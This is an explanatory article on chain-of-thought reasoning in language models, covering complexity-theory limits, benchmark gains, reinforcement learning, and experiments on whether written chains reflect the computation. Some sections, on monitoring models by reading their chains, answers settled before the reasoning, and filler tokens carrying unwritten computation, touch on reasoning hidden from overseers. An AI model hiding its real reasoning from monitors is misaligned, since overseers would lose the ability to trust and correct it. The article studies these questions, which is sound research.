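A transformer consists of layers that run in order. In each layer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the result at every position. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a longer question adds parallel work but no layers. Qwen 2.5 has 28 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version and 64 in its 32-billion version. If the answer is a single token, the calculation behind it can go through at most as many layers in sequence as the model has.

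Suppose the 28-layer model writes 100 tokens before it answers. Each token enters the next pass at the first layer, so a result that took 28 layers to compute is available from the start. A chain of dependent operations can now run through about 2,800 layers. Each token carries little information back to the first layer, less than 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000. Later passes can also use the model's internal state at earlier positions, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, so this adds no depth.

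Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, explain why rows of dots did not help LaMDA in 2022. The model writes the same dot whatever it has worked out, so the dot carries no result back to the first layer.

### What a shallow circuit can do

Theorists describe the limits of a single pass by comparing it to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

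The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input length, but no faster than some fixed power of it. These circuits can multiply and divide large numbers and add up long lists of them. Without MAJORITY gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits can't tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

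*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains that a transformer answering directly can be simulated by a circuit of fixed depth, because small circuits can compute each part of a layer and the number of layers is fixed. The circuit's class depends on precision, the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers. Direct answering stays within TC⁰ if precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to count tokens, and within AC⁰ if precision is constant.

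### Shuffling five cards

Consider five cards and a list of shuffles. The shuffle 3 1 2 5 4 puts the third card first, the first card second, the second card third, and swaps the last two. With written steps, a model can record the order of the cards after every shuffle:

| Shuffle | Order afterward |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 3 1 2 5 4 | C A B E D |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | A B C E D |
| 1 5 3 4 2 | A D C E B |
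| 5 4 3 2 1 | B E C D A |

Each line depends only on the previous line and one shuffle, so a thousand shuffles take a thousand lines, each no harder than the first.

A model that answers directly has to do all this within its layers. The best general method is to combine shuffles in pairs. The first two are equivalent to the single shuffle 1 2 3 5 4, and the last two to 2 4 3 5 1. Combining these gives the final order in two rounds instead of four. A thousand shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20, so the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays fixed.

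A cleverer method almost certainly couldn't get by with a fixed number of rounds, but nobody has proved this. NC¹ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If circuits of fixed depth could track lists of shuffles of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, and most complexity theorists believe they differ.

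A real model may not reach this limit until the sequence of shuffles is very long. If each layer could do one round of pairing, 28 layers could handle 268 million shuffles. Trained models fail much sooner. In Xin's box-swapping test, every Qwen3 model that answered directly scored at chance from four swaps on, although two rounds of pairing would have been enough for four swaps. The test also used only four objects, and tracking four objects is known to be in TC⁰. Complexity theory therefore can't explain those failures. The models had not learned a method that their architecture allows.

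Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to track five objects through a series of shuffles, with new random examples at every training step. Some networks learned only from final answers, and others learned to write the result after each shuffle. Written steps also give a network more to learn from, so a third group learned to predict the same intermediate results but never received them as input. Only the networks that wrote and reread their steps did well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing among five numbers.

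The results were similar on two other tasks that seem to require working in sequence, evaluating a circuit gate by gate and repeatedly squaring a number, keeping the remainder after division by a prime each time. Starting from 3 with the prime 101, for example, the sequence is 9, 81, 97, 16. The contrast was smaller for adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, which lies within TC⁰. On that task, shallow networks with only the extra training signal did well on lists of moderate length, although written steps still helped on long ones.

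### How many steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Together with the results of Li and colleagues, their theorems give the following picture for networks whose precision grows logarithmically:

| Number of steps for an input of length $n$ | Example for $n=1{,}000$ | What the network can solve |
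|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Problems in TC⁰ at most |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | Problems in TC⁰ at most |
| Linear | about 1,000 | All finite-state machines, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| Polynomial | 1 million ($n^2$) | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For example, a machine that tracks the order of five cards has 120 states, one for each possible order. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

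A logarithmic number of steps adds almost nothing because there are so few possible chains. If every token is 0 or 1, ten steps allow 1,024 chains, and a circuit can check them all side by side and keep the one the network would really have written. With 1,000 steps, it would need $2^{1000}$ copies. (Merrill and Sabharwal's own limit for logarithmic steps was looser. They placed such networks in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory.)

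To show what longer chains make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by generating one token for each step the machine takes. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so each token records the symbol written and the direction of movement. Attention adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position, then retrieves the symbol written the last time the machine was there.

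Li and colleagues used circuits instead. Each token gives the output of one gate, so $T$ tokens are enough for a circuit of $T$ gates. For example, to compute "$x_2$ and not $x_1$" with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the network first writes 1 for "not $x_1$", then reads that 1 and $x_2$ and writes 1 as the answer.

Both constructions are idealized, with network weights chosen by hand to make the proof work. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest, and they slightly alter the normalization inside the network. Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length and store the circuit's wiring in the numbers that mark each token's position.

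Proofs that networks can solve certain problems with steps don't depend on unproved assumptions, but most claims that networks can't solve the same problems by answering directly do. A linear number of steps adds power if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and a polynomial number adds power if TC⁰ and P differ, which is a weaker assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a logarithmic number of steps is too few to decide whether one node in a directed graph can reach another, assuming L is smaller than the related class NL.

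Two limits on direct answering don't depend on this assumption. A transformer with constant precision can't directly compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd) on inputs of every length, but it can with written steps. And according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with $L$ layers fails at a task that applies functions one after another, once the input is long enough. For the 28-layer Qwen model, that length is about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, so the theorem places no practical limit on it.

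### Did the discoveries of autumn 2026 change this?

None of these theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was about how long the hardest 3-SAT problems take, whereas the question about TC⁰ and NC¹ concerns problems that ordinary computers solve almost instantly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says in *Podcast about the Topic* that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm takes roughly $e^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$ steps. That is fast enough to refute the hypothesis but far slower than polynomial time. The algorithm also gives no method for tracking shuffles in a fixed number of rounds.

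Some other theorems about transformers did lose their support. In 2023, for example, Alman and Song used a stronger version of the hypothesis to argue that no algorithm can compute attention much faster than quadratic time when the network's internal numbers are large. That version was refuted along with the original. However, their result concerns how fast a computer can run a transformer, not which additional problems a transformer can solve by writing out steps.

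As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed it as unknown whether TC⁰ equals P, so nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ either. Related discoveries in the following months didn't settle the question. OpenAI's release of October 6 included a proof that algorithms with logarithmic memory gain nothing from random choices. That result concerns the class L but doesn't compare it with TC⁰ or P. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that this result is about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. It doesn't separate TC⁰, NC¹, L or P from one another.

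Another proof from November seems more relevant because it is about ordinary circuits, but it doesn't help separate TC⁰ from NC¹. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that checking a list for duplicates takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive $a$, slightly more than linear. Separating the two classes would require a problem in NC¹ for which circuits of fixed depth need more gates than any power of $n$. Checking for duplicates doesn't meet this requirement, because a shallow circuit can compare all pairs at once.

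One of Merrill and Sabharwal's side results came closest to being undermined. It assumes that recognizing some context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as balanced brackets, takes much more than $n^2$ time. If so, a linear number of written steps isn't enough to recognize all of them. The fastest known method relies on matrix multiplication, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports OpenAI's proof that the time for matrix multiplication grows as $n^{2.25}$. The assumption survives at that exponent, though an exponent of 2 would have put it in serious doubt, and a method that avoids matrix multiplication could still refute it.

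### Learning parity with and without steps

A network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds. Parity is a good example because, with enough precision, a network can count the ones in a single pass and check whether the total is odd. With written steps, a model can instead record after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the bits 1 0 1 1 0 1, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means the total is even.

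Learning is much harder if only some bits count and the network has to find out which, as in Barak's experiment. If 6 of 30 bits matter, there are 593,775 possible sets. A guess with five of the bits right and one wrong predicts the answer correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. So training on final answers gives the network almost no indication that it is getting closer to the right set.

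Now suppose the training data also includes intermediate results, each the parity of just two earlier values. For the first step, the network has to find the right pair among 435, and each later step is a search of similar size. Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that gradient descent (small repeated adjustments that reduce the error) needs many updates to learn such parities from answers alone. A one-layer transformer could learn them in a single update when it was trained on the intermediate results with teacher forcing, which means predicting each step from the correct earlier ones. It also learned efficiently when it had to write its own chains during training, provided that it had extra data for checking the steps.

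For parity, written steps change what a network can easily learn more than what it can compute. Whoever wrote the training chains also showed the network which bits matter, and a model that has to discover its own steps doesn't get that help.

### When training data links only nearby concepts

Steps can also help when neither depth nor the difficulty of training is the obstacle. In *Why think step by step?* (2023), Prystawski, Li and Goodman suggest that steps help because people tend to write about closely related things together. A model may have read a lot about A and B together and about B and C together, but nothing that mentions both A and C. Writing out the steps could then let it connect A to C through B.

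Suppose A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, A equals B 90% of the time, B equals C 90% of the time, and C depends on A only through B. C then equals A in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model whose training data never includes A and C together may predict that C is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it first writes a value for B and then predicts C from B, both predictions rely on pairs in its training data, and it recovers the 82%.

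Prystawski and colleagues proved that such a gap exists for a simple chain of variables. They then trained language models on samples from more complicated networks, with only some of the variables visible in each sample. Intermediate steps helped only when the variables that appeared together strongly influenced each other. If the training data had often shown A and C together, the model could have learned their relationship directly and would have gained nothing from writing down B.

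### Tests on ordinary benchmarks

In August 2026, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* tested whether the number of sequential steps in a problem predicts how much a chain helps. Its hypotheses were on public record before most of the results came in. They said that chains would help greatly on mathematics, help moderately on programming, and be useless or harmful on questions that mostly require knowledge. The direct condition allowed 32 tokens on most tests and the chain condition 2,048. These were the gains from chains, in percentage points:

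| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The prediction about mathematics held for all three models. Chains made little difference on the two knowledge tests, contrary to the prediction that they would do harm there. They clearly harmed only the 7-billion-parameter model's programming, and the study doesn't explain why. The programming comparison is also less clean, because direct answers could be up to 256 tokens long, enough to write out a whole program.

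The study cites a larger analysis by Sprague and colleagues, who found that 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. This fits the idea that chain-of-thought mostly helps with calculation, even on a test of general knowledge.

The most informative result comes from sorting problems by how many steps they need. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

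| Steps or equations in the problem | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answer | 54% | 54% | 18% | 7% |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 98% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| MATH, direct answer | 46% | 31% | 22% | 15% |
| MATH, chain of thought | 88% | 88% | 85% | 83% |

Accuracy fell sharply on longer problems when the model answered directly, but barely fell when it wrote out a chain. The last GSM8K column covers only 14 problems, of which the model solved one directly and 13 with a chain. Longer problems may also be harder in other ways, such as having more text to understand or larger numbers.

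These results are consistent with a limit on operations per pass, but they don't confirm the theorems. The study labels GSM8K "P-complete", a term for the hardest problems in P. That term applies to problems whose size can grow without limit, whereas GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. A fixed number of additions and multiplications is in TC⁰, so a transformer with enough layers could in principle do them all in one pass. The study uses the theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu only as motivation, and notes that its design can't separate the benefit of rereading intermediate results from the benefit of using more computation.

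The near-zero gains on the knowledge tests are also hard to interpret because the models already scored between 82% and 95% on ARC-Challenge with direct answers, which left little room to improve. These questions are widely available online too, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

### What this implies about model size

The theorems show that writing out steps lets a network carry out long computations, in which each operation depends on the last, that the same network cannot carry out when it answers directly. This is a qualitative change in process, but it applies at every model size, and the theory does not predict a jump as models grow.

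If anything, the theory makes the 2022 crossover look less fundamental. The networks in these proofs are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough for repeated squaring with written steps. So the small models of 2022 had enough layers to benefit from writing out steps, if they could write correct ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues in which a finetuned 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% on GSM8K with steps and 5.2% without. But a step in a word problem is much harder than evaluating one gate, so a model can be too small to get the steps right.

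More layers also allow more operations in a single pass, which should improve direct answering and leave less for chains to add. The two Qwen models fit this on GSM8K, where the larger one got 40% right with direct answers, well above the smaller one's score, and gained less from chains. In 2022, the gain grew with model size. The pattern reversed here because even the smaller Qwen model got 91% of the problems right with chains, which left little room to improve.

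The theorems also don't guarantee that a trained model will use the power that written steps provide. In principle, a transformer with a long enough chain can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm without a mistake. Yet the reasoning models in Apple's test failed at the Tower of Hanoi even when the prompt included a complete algorithm.

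## Does the written chain do the work?

Written steps affect the answer more when the question is hard for the model. On easy questions, a model often reaches the right answer even after researchers insert a mistake into its chain, and its answer may already be fixed before it writes most of the text. On harder questions, the answer develops more gradually as the model writes, and an inserted mistake is much more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

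A higher score with a chain shows that writing something helped, but not that the model used the steps it wrote. The extra tokens might only have let it do more computation. If the answer doesn't depend on the content of the steps, the gain from chains is weak evidence that the model solves problems by a different process. Much of the research on whether models use their written steps comes from people who want to monitor AI systems by reading their chains. Quanta Magazine quotes the researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, who calls chains "mumblings", and reports growing doubt about whether they reflect a model's inner workings.

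### Corrupting one step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, collected questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. In one example, they changed a step that added 3 apples to 5 so that it added 7 instead. In a bypass, the model still gives 8 apples as the total, without mentioning the change. In a self-correction, it writes that the problem says 3, not 7. In error propagation, it continues from the total of 12 and gives a wrong answer.

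| Test | Accuracy before corruption | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the test was for Gemma, the more often it followed the corrupted step. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests and followed corrupted steps more often, in 12%, 63% and 66% of cases.

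Bypass is hard to distinguish from self-correction. When another language model sorted the continuations, the share of correct ones it labeled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Error propagation is easier to identify because it requires a wrong final answer.

The table also mixes two kinds of corruption. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators, while on the other two tests they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. They therefore ran the missing combinations. Inserting false statements on GSM8K led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, while changing numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard did so in 64.5%. Within MMLU, where all questions share a format, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for questions about global facts. Difficulty matters more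 than the kind of corruption.

The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the scoring program marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample that two people labeled by hand, the rates were 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard. A model that can barely solve a problem might fail after any disturbance, even if it ignored the corrupted step. But words from the corrupted step appeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in bypasses, which suggests the model used the false content.

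Jia and Mu overstate their evidence when they describe chains on easy tasks as decorative. Llama 3.1 8B bypassed the corrupted step in about 80% of GSM8K cases, yet chains raised the same model's GSM8K score by 60 points in the August 2026 tests of chains against direct answers. These results are compatible because the model keeps writing after the corrupted step and can go back to the question for the right number. A bypass shows only that the answer didn't depend on that one step, and the model may still have needed a chain.

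Early corruption did more damage than late corruption. Across the three tests, Gemma gave a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases when the change came a quarter of the way through the chain, and in 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found the opposite in 2025. Late errors would also do more damage if each step had the same chance of repairing an earlier error, because fewer steps would remain. After an early error, Gemma had more chances to fix it, but also seems to have taken more steps that built on it.

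### Recovery in larger models and reasoning models

Larger models recover from bad steps more often. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution containing a mistake, for example 9 × 4 = 15, and asked them to finish it. A wrong calculation lowered accuracy by 50–60% in small models and by much less in large ones. Irrelevant extra sentences lowered accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models.

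These losses are much greater than Gemma's on the same benchmark. One likely reason is that Jia and Mu used only problems Gemma had already solved and had it continue its own chain, while Aravindan and Kejriwal used solutions from the dataset. The 13 models Aravindan and Kejriwal tested come from seven developers and differ in much more than size, so the results don't show whether the ability to recover increases gradually or suddenly with size.

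Models trained to write long reasoning are especially good at recovering when that reasoning is disrupted. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition problems that all nine had solved. It altered each model's own chains by adding a wrong step, adding a made-up mathematical fact, or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, then sampled eight continuations from each altered chain. In most settings, the models reached the right answer in a majority of continuations for nearly every problem, and the larger models did so more reliably.

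Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait", and could more than triple the length of the chain. When another model paraphrased the chain so far without changing its content, the reasoning model expressed less doubt afterward and got fewer answers right. So both the style of a chain and the results it records can affect the answer.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

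A model may also have its answer long before its chain states it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They cut chains off at various points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They trained a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), made the model answer immediately, and asked another language model whether the text so far had reached an answer.

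On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the text didn't reveal the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the chain went on, at almost the same rate in DeepSeek-R1. The contrast between the two tests was weaker in GPT-OSS.

In one MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before the model had written anything, the probe predicted its final answer with more than 90% confidence. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. In another example, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the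 probe's prediction changed.

Even on hard questions, part of the chain seems to come after the answer is settled. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping the chain once the probe was sufficiently confident could save 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond. The probe's answers kept 97% of the original accuracy on both.

The MMLU results also varied with model size. At the beginning of a chain, the probe did little better than chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and best for the full 671-billion-parameter model. It did about equally well for the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On these questions, the smallest model depended most on its chain. In 2022 only large models gained from chains, but the small models of that time wrote chains too poor to depend on.

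### Replacing the steps with filler

Another way to test what the steps contribute is to replace them with filler tokens. Google did this with LaMDA in 2022, using dots, and found no improvement in performance. Several recent models, however, benefit from filler without special training.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models that had to answer immediately. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 stood between the question and the answer. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems had two four-digit numbers. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

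| Model | Arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any particular answer. The gains from filler are small compared with those from written chains on the same problems. At least on these tasks, the content of the steps contributes much more than their length.

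Some of the gain from filler may not come from extra computation. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen3 from using the question while it processed the filler, the model couldn't work on the problem during that time, but filler still improved its multiplication in prompts without worked examples. The kind of filler also mattered. Qwen3 gained nothing from counting in the test above, but some other sequences helped.

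In the full results, GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the arithmetic problems without filler, and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking models by these scores because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. For these two models, they also couldn't place the filler in the answer themselves. The scoring is all-or-nothing, so a moderate improvement in each operation could account for much of the apparent jump between versions.

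How well a model answers without a written chain also depends on its training. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Deng and colleagues, who gradually removed the written steps from a model's training examples. After this finetuning, the model solved more than half of the GSM8K problems with no visible reasoning. Model size alone therefore does not determine the gap in accuracy between answering with and without a chain.

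### What happens during the dots

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models processed filler. One task was to solve small systems of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Starting from 51, the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

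The intermediate values showed up in the models' internal states at the filler positions. To test whether the models used them, the researchers copied the stored states for the dots from one problem into another with a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the answer to the first problem. So these states influenced the answer, but when the swap changed it, it usually didn't become the first problem's answer.

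DeepSeek's computation looked different with filler dots than with a written chain. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared in its internal states just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread across more positions. This fits the theory that dots allow more parallel work but can't carry a result back to the first layer. However, Brauer and colleagues compared them by eye on a single task, and they don't claim to have shown that the two methods are different algorithms.

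In an experiment with commercial models from 2023, which Brauer and colleagues cite, replacing the chain with dots gave no benefit. The benefit in newer models therefore looks like an emergent ability, as the term was used in 2022. But nobody has measured it in a series of models that differ only in size, and it doesn't simply increase with size. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained four points on a task about the letters in names and nothing on addition. For DeepSeek V3, the gain grew smoothly as the filler got longer, then leveled off and declined.

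### Is the reasoning itself a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that chains of thought imitate patterns from the training data and fail on problems that don't match those patterns. This claim is independent of the one made by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who used "mirage" to mean that sudden jumps in ability can come from the scoring.

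Zhao and colleagues trained tiny language models from scratch on strings of four letters, so that they could control exactly what a model had seen. The main model had four layers. The problems used two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the last letter to the front, so ABCD becomes DABC. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the result of the first before giving its answer.

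When the test used the same combination of operations as the training data, the model got everything right. In one other test, the model had to do the alphabet move twice after training on every other pair of operations. It wrote the correct intermediate string every time but gave the right answer in only 0.01% of cases. Zhao and colleagues found that it tended to follow the most similar combination it had seen. For ABCD, that would mean writing NOPQ correctly and then moving the Q to the front, instead of repeating the alphabet move to get back to ABCD.

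The reverse also happened. A model trained only on the alphabet move followed by the position move was tested on the opposite order. It got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong, because it still applied the moves in the order it had learned, and the order doesn't affect the result.

Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with three or five letters, and it added or dropped letters to keep its chains at the familiar length. Models trained on two operations failed on problems with one or three. Random tokens inserted into the prompt also caused many errors, mainly when they disrupted the letters or the names of the operations. But finetuning on a very small share of new examples, about 0.015%, was generally enough for the model to learn a new combination quickly. Zhao and colleagues regard this as patching a gap rather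 than learning to reason.

The metric argument does apply to how sudden these failures look. In one series of tests, the training data became less and less similar to the test problems. Exact match fell from 100% to 0.01% and then to zero, which looks like an immediate collapse. Edit distance, where 0 is perfect, shows a steadier decline because it rose from 0 to 0.13, 0.17 and 0.30. The models failed at the task under either metric.

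Zhao and colleagues write that their principles extend to large pretrained models, and in the version published in July 2026 they still call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support such conclusions. He also argues that the letter task is computation, not reasoning, because there is only one procedure to follow and never a reason to change course. Zhao and colleagues also don't compare the models with people, who do worse outside their own field too.

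The objection about size is strong. Zhao and colleagues repeated a finetuning experiment with models of other sizes and got similar results, but those models were also trained only on letter strings. Training on only two or three combinations of operations does little to teach a network that operations can be combined freely, while a large language model has been trained on an enormous variety of procedures. The largest PaLM, for example, could usually join the last letters of four names after seeing examples with only two.

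Even a small model trained on short chains can sometimes solve problems that need longer ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small transformer learned a single artificial task, following a series of links, from training problems that took at most four steps. It then solved every test problem, including some that took up to 11.

The new 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 is harder to reconcile with the claim that chains only reproduce familiar patterns. The training data could not have contained the whole solution, because nobody had found it. The model may have built it from familiar steps, but it would still have had to combine them in a new way, which the four-layer networks could not do.

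A written step can help a model predict the right answer even if the model wrote it purely by copying the style of worked solutions.

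## Does reinforcement learning create new reasoning or make existing reasoning more frequent?

Reinforcement learning can do both. On ordinary mathematics problems, most of the gain that researchers have traced comes from solutions the base model already found occasionally. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning has also led models to use procedures they almost never used before, but only when training had at least partial success to build on.

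### Training on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model writes solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one or runs the model's code on test cases. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Nobody grades the steps or shows the model a worked solution.

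Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same question and scores each attempt relative to the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The reward $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. This is a good reason to suspect that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model already does, since it seems unable to reward something the model never does.

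The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company started from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, used no worked solutions, and rewarded only right answers and the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's solutions grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. An intermediate version broke off its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the beginning, which the developers call an "aha moment". They concluded that the model had developed advanced problem-solving strategies on its own.

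### The pass@k test

The rise on AIME doesn't show whether the model found new solutions or found old ones more often. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. It will almost certainly fail a single-attempt test, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts ($1-0.99^{100}$). If training raises the success rate to 80%, a single-attempt test would seem to show a new ability, although the base model could already reach the answer. Training has probably made existing solutions more frequent if the trained model does better at $k=1$ but the base model matches it at large $k$. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails at every feasible $k$, training has probably added something.

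Given enough attempts at each problem, the base model can even solve more problems than the trained model. On a test of ten problems, for example, the base model might solve each problem in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves seven of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 40% | 99% |
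| After training | 63% | 70% | 70% |

Training has made this model far more useful if it gets one attempt, and worse if it gets a hundred.

A score of zero at large $k$ only puts an upper bound on a model's success rate. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its true rate could still be up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the limit is 0.3%. The rate is never exactly zero, because even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so calling a solution "new" after reinforcement learning can only mean that the base model could not reach it in practice.

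Success at large $k$ can also be misleading, because a model may guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries.

### Solutions the base model could already find

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, they compared Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions of them trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Within a single training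 run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell, much as in the table.

To find out how much of this was guessing, the researchers read the chains of thought that led to rare correct answers on GSM8K. The base model and the trained model each had 25 questions that they solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. At least one chain was fully correct for 24 of the base model's questions and 23 of the trained model's. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing is unlikely to produce code that passes every test.

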